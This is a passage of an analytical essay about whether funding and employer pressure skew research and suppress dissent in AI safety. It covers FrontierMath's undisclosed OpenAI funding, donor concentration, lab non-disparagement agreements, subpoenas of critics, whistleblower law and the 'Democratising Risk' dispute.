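In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished maths problems for testing AI models, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch then added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about the funding, and in January 2025, after complaints, Epoch explained that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI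 also had most of the problems and their solutions, which it had verbally agreed not to train models on. Epoch said it was holding back a set of problems from OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open about the partnership.

The secrecy was a failure because people reading OpenAI's score couldn't take the company's access to the test into account, but it doesn't show that OpenAI influenced any result. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, it published a score of about 10%, well below what OpenAI had announced, although the model and the testing conditions were somewhat different. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish that score.

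A Herfindahl index of Epoch's donors would have left out OpenAI's payments, because OpenAI paid as a client. Epoch now lists its work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not how much each paid. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it some financial interest in the industry's success whoever its donors are.

A donor with no written power over a grantee's findings can still decline to renew its grant. Coefficient's main grants to Epoch arrived in June 2022, April 2023, April 2024, April 2025 and October 2026, so Epoch has always needed another within about a year and a half. That is normal for a charity, but 96% of Epoch's donations come from Coefficient, so Epoch's managers must at least wonder what would annoy Coefficient, even if nothing would.

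### When Good Ventures withdrew

Some of Coefficient's grantees faced non-renewal in 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and would by default stop expanding into new ones. The cuts came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Good Ventures explained that its leaders felt stretched too thin and wanted to concentrate on strategies they were "more bought in" on. Good Ventures, not the staff of Open Philanthropy (as Coefficient was then called), made the decision.

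Commenters on the EA Forum post *An update from Good Ventures* named wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and the possible moral status of digital minds among the causes affected. The research group Rethink Priorities had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. One of its members reported in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that another foundation had stepped in to fund the insect research until the end of 2026, but that other projects had no secure funding.

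Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna were avoiding causes that might hurt their reputations or were "weird" in other damaging ways. Moskovitz first replied that this was basically right, then withdrew his agreement when readers reduced everything to public relations. He said he was also short of time, energy and political influence, and worried about retribution for his political work. He wrote that many people in San Francisco still blamed him for a controversial district attorney because of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported the man. Habryka repeated the charge a year later, claiming that Moskovitz's growing concern for his reputation had put Open Philanthropy in a straitjacket (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*).

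Moskovitz was entitled to stop paying for things he didn't believe in, and nobody in the thread showed that he had asked for a particular finding. The episode is still revealing, because the donor overruled his own grantmakers and said that he didn't sufficiently trust their judgement. Anyone who studies capture by looking only at Coefficient's staff and procedures would miss the person with the final say. Moskovitz also accepted Habryka's report that his decisions were having a *chilling effect*, meaning that people withhold criticism because they expect punishment, whether or not anyone would punish them. He said he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it. (Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had already described fears about grants after writing a critical paper in 2021.)

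Berger himself called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk". Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had made the problem worse by discouraging his attempts to set up other funding schemes. Another commenter replied that Tallinn was already funding them, so money from Open Philanthropy would hardly have made them more independent. Moskovitz said he wanted more donors too, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

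In October 2025 Berger's organisation reported that Good Ventures had become willing to fund work on digital minds again, and to consider a wider range of "right-of-center AI policy". So the donor had apparently, for a time, limited its funding of AI policy work on the right. For the question of capture, this matters more than the limits on shrimp and insect work, which has little to do with whether AI safety's experts are right. A field where conservative work is harder to fund will end up with fewer conservatives to check its reasoning.

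### Whether findings follow the money

Medicine has the best measurements of how funding affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by others. It reports *risk ratios*, which divide the share of sponsored studies that have some feature by the share of other studies that have it.

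| What sponsored studies reported, compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of the other studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. The ratio for harms is uninformative because its interval runs from well below 1 to nearly 3. Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of quality and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment, so a careful reader of any single study would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

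*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of psychiatric drugs that tested exactly the same drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. If companies were simply paying for trials of drugs that they had good reason to think would work, one drug's advantage over another should have been about the same whoever paid. Unpublished trials accounted for an important part of the difference, and Oostrom thinks that registering trials in advance may prevent it.

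AI evaluators mostly summarise evidence about somebody else's product, so they may have more in common with people who write medical reviews. Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interest and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* found that reviews with financial conflicts of interest were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions (risk ratio 1.98, confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11). It found no evidence of a difference in the reviews' numerical results, which two of the studies it used had also compared. If AI evaluators behave in the same way, their bias will be in the summary, so a sceptic should read the tables of results first.

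These effects are large enough to matter but much too small to justify ignoring every sponsored study. They also come from companies testing products they sell, a different relationship from the one between Moskovitz and a safety researcher.

The Stanford Review, DataRepublican and Tyler Johnston all traced who paid whom in the dispute over AI safety, but none measured whether findings changed with the funder. Their arguments don't include a comparison like Cochrane's for AI safety research, if one exists. A study could copy Oostrom's design by collecting tests of the same model for the same danger from evaluators with different funders, including governments and the labs themselves. People who don't know who funded each test would then score how alarming its result and its conclusion were. There may be too few such tests for a clear answer yet.

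Such a study would have to decide in advance which direction counts as bias. A worried donor might prefer alarming findings, a lab might prefer reassuring ones, and an investor in one lab might prefer alarming findings about its rivals. Coefficient gave Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. The following summer, OpenAI brought Redwood in to examine the Hugging Face break-in, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's premises with two researchers from METR, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, has a stake in Anthropic, so any pull from his money would have been towards harshness about OpenAI, whereas people usually use "captured auditor" to mean one that is too lenient on the company it examines.

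### Bias without corruption

Dates can clear an individual researcher who was worried about AI before she met her funder. Unfortunately, they don't clear the field.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how industry funding affected research on drugs for irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so in the late 1970s it seemed plausible that suppressing them would save lives. The cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed the idea cautiously, and his colleagues tested drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Two more enthusiastic researchers, Morganroth and Winkle, measured only whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth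 kept his funding, published many papers and sat on official advisory panels, and the quick method became standard even among researchers who took no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth's opinions were the same before and after he took the money. The companies didn't need to change anyone's mind because researchers already disagreed about methods, the profession rewarded productivity, and the companies were free to choose whom to fund.

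Holman and Bruner checked this reasoning by adapting Kevin Zollman's simulation of scientists choosing between two methods. In their version, 20 scientists compare giving no drug, which succeeds 50% of the time, with a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. Each has her own way of measuring success, so the drug looks better to some of them than it is. Now and then one scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of someone already there:

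chance of copying scientist k = Eₖ ÷ (sum of E over everyone remaining)

where E is the number of trials a scientist runs per round. The company gives extra trials to anyone whose method makes the drug look at least three percentage points better than it really is. If everyone runs 75 trials, each scientist has about a 5% chance of training the newcomer. An extra 100 trials raise a funded scientist's chance to about 11%. Over many rounds her method spreads, and the group becomes less likely to settle on the truth. The more the company spends, the worse the group does, even though every scientist is honest and updates correctly on what she sees.

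An independent funder can make the problem worse by rewarding the most productive scientists, because this gives more money to those whom the company has already made productive. Holman and Bruner propose that the funder ignore industry-funded work when judging merit.

This is uncomfortable for AI safety, because its donors openly look for people who share their concern. The researchers could all be sincere and have chosen the subject freely, and the field could still have drifted towards whatever its main donor found convincing. However, the simulation assumes that the company's preferred answer is wrong. If a donor happened to be right, selection would move the field towards the truth faster, as early support for a neglected danger might have done in AI safety. Labs can also select researchers, by hiring those whose methods make models look safe enough to release and giving them more computing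 power than any charity can.

Winkle's cancelled contracts suggest comparing how Coefficient treats grantees whose results make AI look slower, safer or less remarkable than Coefficient expected with how it treats equally productive grantees whose results confirm its fears. Its support for Epoch is mildly reassuring, because Epoch takes no position on AI progress and describes its staff as split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world. A list of the applicants Coefficient rejected would be much better evidence.

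### Money from AI shares

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Early in 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion, Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, based on an estimate that each owned about 1.8% of it. If their stakes were unchanged, the pledges would now be worth roughly $150 billion, but new shares issued since then have probably diluted those stakes.

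In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they spent 10% of it a year, that would be $37 billion. Most of that will presumably go to other causes, but if 5% of it went to AI safety, the field would get $1.85 billion a year, more than three times what all the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave in 2025.

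If the bulletin's forecasts for 2026 are right, Coefficient's share would fall from 72% to about 56%, and the effective number of donors, calculated from the Herfindahl index, would rise from 1.8 to 2.6. However, one of the largest new donors is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The index doesn't account for donors' financial interests, so a field with ten equal donors who all held shares in AI labs would have an excellent score despite a serious conflict of interest.

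TNW argues that outside scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny, so a crash would cut auditors' budgets just when their work was most needed. This is right if the crash follows an accident, but if AI shares fell because the technology had disappointed, there would be less to audit. Charities can also protect themselves by having donors sell their shares early.

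The larger worry is who will pay the people who check Anthropic's claims. The company's February 2026 safety policy calls for reviewers with no financial interest in it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews. METR is one of those nonprofits, so its donor rules matter a great deal.

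Employees who donate could influence the field through their choice of groups to fund, without asking anyone for a favourable review. Transformer expects little of the money to reach groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI. Holly Elmore has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal alone doesn't prove this, because a grantmaker could honestly believe that campaigning for a pause is harmful, as several of the safety experts Euan McLean interviewed did. A fairer test would start by recording which safety groups supported binding limits on frontier labs before Anthropic's shares went on sale. If their income then grew much more slowly over five years than that of equally productive groups that preferred voluntary standards, the donors would be choosing whom to fund as the drug companies did.

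Berger told Smith "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" when asked about the impression that Coefficient is becoming Anthropic's charity. That is true so far, because most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from a Facebook fortune. But Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth. Berger said he had basically no idea how much would come. In the same interview, he defended charitable funding of AI oversight by saying of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". If Anthropic's shareholders came to supply most of Coefficient's money for AI safety, that argument would apply to Coefficient's own grants. Outsiders could track this if Coefficient published each year how much of its AI safety money came from each lab's shareholders.

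## Testing for suppressed dissent

If a donor frightens off a critic, or an employer buys a critic's silence, the critical paper may never appear, and a survey of published opinion will then show more agreement than there is. People who already believe dissent is being suppressed can make the opposite mistake and treat every missing complaint as further evidence of it. But silencing someone usually takes a contract, an email or a threat, and some of these become public.

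The table ranks kinds of evidence, strongest first, by roughly how much rarer each would be in an organisation that tolerated criticism.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written gag terms | Someone had the power to punish criticism | Lawyers copy standard clauses, and the people who signed may have had no complaints |
| Documented retaliation | A critic paid a price | The critic may have lost the job or grant for another reason |
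| Withdrawn or blocked papers | Particular findings stayed out of print | Managers also block papers because they are bad |
| Named testimony | What one person saw, from a witness others can question | The witness may have a grudge or a new employer to please |
| Anonymous testimony | Somebody was worried enough to talk to a reporter | Readers can't judge the motive, and several reports may share one source |
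| Inference from silence | Very little | Most people never criticise an employer in public |

The order is flexible. For example, a former employee's sworn testimony, backed by the emails, is better evidence than a clause that a lawyer copied from a template.

### Asking people who are afraid to answer

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people in AI safety have kept quiet about a disagreement for fear of losing a job or a grant. If she asks them outright, the frightened ones may lie. A *list experiment* lets them confess without revealing who confessed. She splits her respondents at random into two groups and shows the first group four harmless statements, such as "I have changed jobs in the past two years". They tell her how many of the four are true of them, but not which ones. The second group gets the same four statements plus the sensitive one. If the first group averages 2.1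 and the second 2.4, then

share who kept quiet = 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, or about 30%

With random assignment, the groups should differ on the harmless statements only by chance, so the 0.3 difference should come from the extra statement. She can also ask a third group the sensitive question openly. If only 10% of them say yes, about 20% of the field has kept quiet and won't admit it.

The harmless statements add a lot of noise. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of the estimate is

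standard error = √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 500 people in each, the 95% confidence interval around 30% runs from about 18% to 42%. With 100 in each, it runs from 2% to 58%, which is nearly useless. AI safety is so small that a large part of the field would have to take part.

The method also fails to protect anyone to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one is true of them. Designers therefore choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. Even a good result would measure only whether people are afraid, not whether anyone has been punished.

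Nobody seems to have published a list experiment on AI safety, so any figure for how many people in the field keep quiet about their disagreements is a guess.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic had leavers sign

OpenAI had the clearest gag terms in the field. An exit letter and release from OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their *vested* equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Those who signed promised not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party in a way calculated to harm the company's reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true criticism. They also had to keep the terms secret from everyone except their immediate family, lawyer, accountant and tax adviser. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take the equity back. The release let them give information to government agencies, but not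 to a newspaper.

OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019. The public learned of them in May 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left, refused to sign and talked to the news site Vox. Sam Altman replied that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity", in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. On 23 May the company told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms, and a spokesperson said it was "incredibly sorry", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It made an exception for agreements that bound both sides. Gizmodo noted that Altman and other executives had reportedly signed some of the documents, which sat awkwardly with their claims not to have known about the threat to equity. (Executives do sign things without reading them closely.)

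Altman's defence is weaker than it sounds, because a threat that keeps everyone quiet never has to be carried out. The terms also made the silence of OpenAI's former staff before May 2024 almost useless as evidence. Contented and unhappy people were both likely to say nothing, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposes a way to make former employees' silence informative again. Some companies post a notice that they have never received a secret government order for customer data, and delete it if they get one. Former OpenAI employees could similarly announce that they are free to criticise the company, and readers would then wonder whether those who made no announcement are restricted. Many engineers wouldn't bother to announce anything, so silence would be stronger evidence from someone who now evaluates AI labs or advises governments on them.

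Anthropic's terms were milder but also secret. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka wrote that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed in July that such terms had been standard in severance agreements. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and wouldn't enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. He also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point", which Habryka called "a straightforward lie".

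Neel Nanda, who worked at Anthropic for six months and left in 2022, then published clauses from his agreement. One clearly required both sides to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. Other agreements may have been vaguer, but McCandlish's wording made this promise of secrecy sound like careless drafting.

One commenter with a start-up replied that both severance templates he had received, from an investor and a law firm, contained the same two kinds of clause. If he is right that they are common, Anthropic's use of them is weak evidence about its motives, but a clause copied without thought can still silence people. Anthropic's terms were also quite different from OpenAI's. Nanda got cash for signing and had no equity to lose, whereas an OpenAI employee who refused to sign risked losing pay already earned. Anthropic had also paid for an independent lawyer to advise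 Nanda.

Anthropic released Nanda from the clause when he asked, and what he then said publicly about the company was mild. He was "broadly a fan" of it, and his main criticism was that it was too willing to push the technology forward and said too little in public about why. He also said he would seriously consider going back, which gave him a reason to be polite. But his case is still evidence that such a clause doesn't always conceal a scandal.

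### Pressure on directors, researchers and critics

In October 2023 Helen Toner, a Georgetown University policy researcher on OpenAI's board, and her colleagues published a paper called *Decoding Intentions*. *Decoding Intentions* criticised the hype that ChatGPT had set off and praised Anthropic for at first holding back its own chatbot, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Altman reprimanded Toner. He complained that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, according to Futurism's account of an email seen by The New York Times. The Times also reported that he tried to remove her from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*.

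The email is good evidence that Altman objected. The claim that he tried to remove Toner relies more on unnamed insiders. Most chief executives would be annoyed if a director publicly praised a competitor's restraint over their own company's, particularly during an investigation. But OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity rather than to investors, so candour about safety was arguably part of Toner's job.

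She did lose her seat, though not directly because of the paper. In November she and three other directors fired Altman. He returned within days after staff threatened to leave en masse, and she resigned. Toner wrote at the time that the board had not been trying to slow OpenAI down (Fortune, 2023). In an interview the following May, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said that his dismissal was partly retaliation for his memo to the board about weak security. OpenAI said that he had leaked information and that the memo had nothing to do with his firing. Without the internal messages, outsiders can't tell who is right.

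Accounts of blocked research at OpenAI depend more on anonymous sources. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that four people told WIRED in 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish work on how AI might harm the economy, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two economists. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a farewell message that the team risked becoming a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). OpenAI denied suppressing anything and said it had expanded its economic research.

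In spring 2026 The New York Times reported a similar complaint. Anonymous sources claimed that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's lobbying, had killed or sidelined five studies. The studies were on AI's environmental impact, the gender gap among ChatGPT users, the gap between cities and the countryside, ChatGPT's influence on career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Saunders summarises the report in *AI Politics 13* and points out that nobody knows what the studies would have found.

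Two executives made these stories more credible by what they said on the record. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff after Cunningham left that the company was not just a research institution but also "an actor in the world", and so had to take responsibility for outcomes. Lehane told the Times, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Both were defending a policy of choosing research partly by its usefulness to OpenAI, which would tend to produce the gaps the anonymous sources describe.

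Even so, no blocked manuscript has surfaced, and dropping a project is less serious than burying a finished result. OpenAI had also published on one of the five topics. In a 2025 paper that Cunningham co-wrote, the company's researchers estimated that the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT had largely closed. That was welcome news for OpenAI, so publishing it doesn't show what the company would have done with an embarrassing number. Readers should treat OpenAI's economic research like a drug company's trials and ask what is missing before trusting the average published result.

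OpenAI has subpoenaed some of its outside critics. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home. The subpoena demanded his private messages about SB 53, the California safety law that Encode had supported, among other things. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had received one too. A few months earlier, the Midas Project and another watchdog had published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of evidence about the company's leadership and safety culture that Nolan (2025) described in Fortune.

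Kwon explained that OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and that the company wanted to know who was funding such groups. This is a fair reason to ask about Musk's money but a poor one to ask for messages about a state law. Johnston wrote that he would happily have said he had no money from Musk, but that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

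American litigators often demand far more than they expect to get, so a broad subpoena is weaker evidence of intimidation than it may seem to someone who has never received one. It can still frighten a nonprofit with a handful of staff. One OpenAI employee, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. His worry suggests that criticizing OpenAI felt risky from the inside, but he kept his job, which suggests the company tolerated his criticism.

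### The claim that grants buy silence

The evidence about funders is thinner. In January 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published "Doing EA Better", a critique of more than 20,000 words. They argued that EA welcomes *shallow* critiques, which make technical corrections in the group's own language, but resists *deep* ones, which attack its leaders or its basic methods. They thought that because EA had so few donors, all closely connected, it was rational for anyone with a deep critique to keep quiet.

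They also said that each of them had reached most of the criticisms alone and learned only in private conversation that others agreed. Irving Janis described the same pattern in groups that mistake silence for unanimity. Their account is therefore testimony of groupthink from inside the movement, though the witnesses are anonymous and self-selected.

The post contains few examples of people suffering for their criticism. It mentions a writer who feared for their career and so used a pseudonym for an essay on the danger of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires. It also mentions a commenter who gave reasons to be wary of Sam Bankman-Fried, then deleted the comment after readers downvoted it. The post says most of it was written before FTX collapsed, so hindsight is less of a problem.

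John Halstead, a researcher who had worked at a leading EA organisation, replied that the movement was unusually open to criticism. He had argued that most of the money it had spent was badly allocated, and his career had benefited. Aschenbrenner had criticised EA's views on economic growth as a teenager and had also benefited. Halstead asked for examples of people who had suffered, other than Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, whose case he considered unproven. He added that the critics couldn't cite their own use of pseudonyms as proof that people needed them.

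The authors answered that there were few examples because fear stops criticism from appearing. This may be true, but they could say the same about a movement with no fear in it, so their answer adds no evidence. Halstead's reply also has a gap, because his list of people who spoke and prospered leaves out anyone who kept quiet because they expected to be punished. The authors said that he was too well established, and too close to the movement's orthodoxy, to judge.

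Dustin Moskovitz's later admission of a chilling effect is better evidence than anything in the exchange, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. It shows that some people were afraid, but not that any funder punished a critic. Someone could test for punishment by comparing Coefficient's grant renewal rates for its public critics and for equally productive grantees who hadn't criticised it. A list experiment could estimate how many grantees are afraid, if somebody other than their funder ran it.

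### Critics who spoke up

A great deal of dissent did become public. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked labs to drop non-disparagement agreements about risk, set up anonymous reporting channels and promise not to retaliate. Every current OpenAI employee who signed did so anonymously. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* asked why people who were finally speaking out had made so few specific charges. The signatories may have been bound by ordinary confidentiality obligations, or may have had less to reveal than readers hoped. Far more people signed the July 2026 letter from lab employees.

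Other employees voiced concerns as they left. By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had gone within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). That October, OpenAI disbanded Miles Brundage's team on readiness for advanced AI, and he said it had become hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler called the race between labs a "very risky gamble". In May 2026, a former safety employee, Rosie Campbell, and a director who had voted to fire Altman testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Both suggested that OpenAI was falling short of its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Their accounts are stronger evidence than a leak because they were named and OpenAI's lawyers could question them, although Musk's lawyers had an interest in choosing witnesses who would help him.

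Anthropic gets open criticism from the same network that supposedly protects it. Jaan Tallinn, whose fund supports Encode, was an early investor in Anthropic. Encode's lawyer, Calvin, still published a list of nine complaints about the company in autumn 2026. They included its retreat from a promise to stop development if it couldn't show that the risks were under control, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. In a reply that thezvi reprinted, Dario Amodei thanked him, said that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day", and conceded that some of the complaints were justified. It is easier for a company to welcome criticism from another organisation than from its own employees, but fear of Encode's donors evidently didn't keep Calvin quiet.

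| Person | Dissent | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement | OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity, whether or not people had signed; he founded a group that forecasts AI progress |
| Helen Toner | Co-wrote a paper critical of OpenAI, then voted to fire Altman | Left the board and carried on with AI policy work |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Sent OpenAI's board a memo on security | OpenAI fired him, for reasons that he disputes; he started an investment fund |
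| Steven Adler | Criticised the race between labs after leaving OpenAI | Co-leads Guidelight AI Standards |
| Tom Cunningham | Objected to limits on OpenAI's economic research | Joined METR |
| Nathan Calvin | Supported SB 53 and criticised OpenAI and Anthropic | Received OpenAI's subpoena; remained at Encode |

These people mostly lost a position or some peace of mind, then found other work, often in the same field. That is mildly reassuring, but the table includes only people who spoke out. Someone with a visa to renew or no savings may have weighed the same risks and kept quiet.

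Nearly all of them also thought the labs were being too reckless, so AI safety nonprofits had good reason to hire them. Their stories are evidence that a lab can make life difficult for people who worry about AI. Evidence of groupthink would have to show people who worry about AI punishing colleagues who don't. Testing for that would mean following openly sceptical researchers, such as Nora Belrose, whom Euan McLean interviewed, to see whether they lost grants, jobs or invitations because of their scepticism, and nobody seems to have done this.

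### What the law protects

The "Right to Warn" signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal. SB 53 partly fixed this in California from January 2026. Developers of frontier models may not punish a safety employee, or use contracts to silence one, for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a *catastrophic risk*, even if no law is being broken. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

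The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an economist like Cunningham would fall outside it. It applies to reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but not to reports to journalists. OpenAI's 2024 release already allowed employees to give information to government agencies, so SB 53 would have done little to loosen the release's ban on public criticism.

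European law goes further in some ways. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. They can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But they must be reporting a breach of the Act, so a European researcher worried about something legal may have less protection than a Californian one.

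None of these laws would help a grantee who fears her donor, because a foundation can decline to renew a grant for any reason or none. "Doing EA Better" would have no more legal protection today than it had in 2023.

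## The 2021 paper "Democratising Risk" and the reported pressure on its authors

When John Halstead asked for examples of people who had suffered for criticising effective altruism, he excluded Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, whose case he considered unproven. Their case is worth examining because Cremer described it in detail under her own name and several funders replied publicly.

Cremer was an insider. According to *The good delusion* (2022), a magazine article about the movement, the German magazine *Stern* profiled her in 2017 as a 22-year-old convert who had once sold fair-trade coffee for charity and now wanted to do good more effectively. By 2021 she was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Open Philanthropy had given FHI more than $14 million, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded CSER. Both therefore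 had reason to care what these donors thought of them.

### The techno-utopian approach

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that the study of existential risk had grown out of a "techno-utopian approach" that still dominated it. This approach combines *total utilitarianism*, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, including by adding happy people; *transhumanism*, the view that enhanced or digital beings could have far better lives than ours; and *strong longtermism*, the view that in some situations we ought to do whatever we expect to be best for the very long run. Not every author in the field accepts all of this, but Cremer and Kemp found much of it in the most widely read books and papers.

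The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI, built this vision into his definition of existential risk, which counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. If humanity lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe under his definition, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accepted that an unusual view may be right, but thought it dangerous for a small group to rely on one when everybody's survival was at stake.

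They also considered the field's methods weak. Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens "humanity's long-term potential", so someone has to decide what that potential is and how much of it must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and they couldn't see how anyone could check that estimate. They complained that the field mostly studied a short list of hazards, such as engineered pandemics and asteroids, one at a time. Climate scientists also study how exposed and vulnerable people are, and whether responses to a danger make it worse.

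Bostrom's use of expected value, which multiplies how good an outcome is by its probability, worried them too. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could one day exist, and that someone can lower the chance of losing that future by one part in 10²⁰. Then

expected lives gained = 0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³²

which is over 10²² times the number of people alive today. With numbers like these, even a tiny and speculative reduction in risk outweighs almost any sacrifice in the present.

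Cremer and Kemp thought governments could use such reasoning to justify extreme measures. Bostrom had described a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities can stop anyone who tries to build a doomsday weapon. Cremer and Kemp also criticised scholars for treating new technology as inevitable. Ord, for instance, considered AI the biggest existential risk of the coming century, yet recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than a halt to its development.

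"Democratising Risk" proposed fairly modest remedies. It recommended that researchers study the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different possible futures, state their moral and factual assumptions, and borrow better risk-assessment methods from climate science and disaster planning. It also recommended that the field recruit people with more varied backgrounds and values, and submit its policy proposals to deliberation by ordinary citizens, for example in citizens' assemblies.

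### What Cremer alleged

In late December 2021 Cremer described the paper's reception in a post on the EA Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). The published paper was version 28. About 20 or more people had reviewed it, and she and Kemp had sought out around half of them because they expected them to be sceptical. (In a later comment she recalled roughly 30 people commenting on drafts.)

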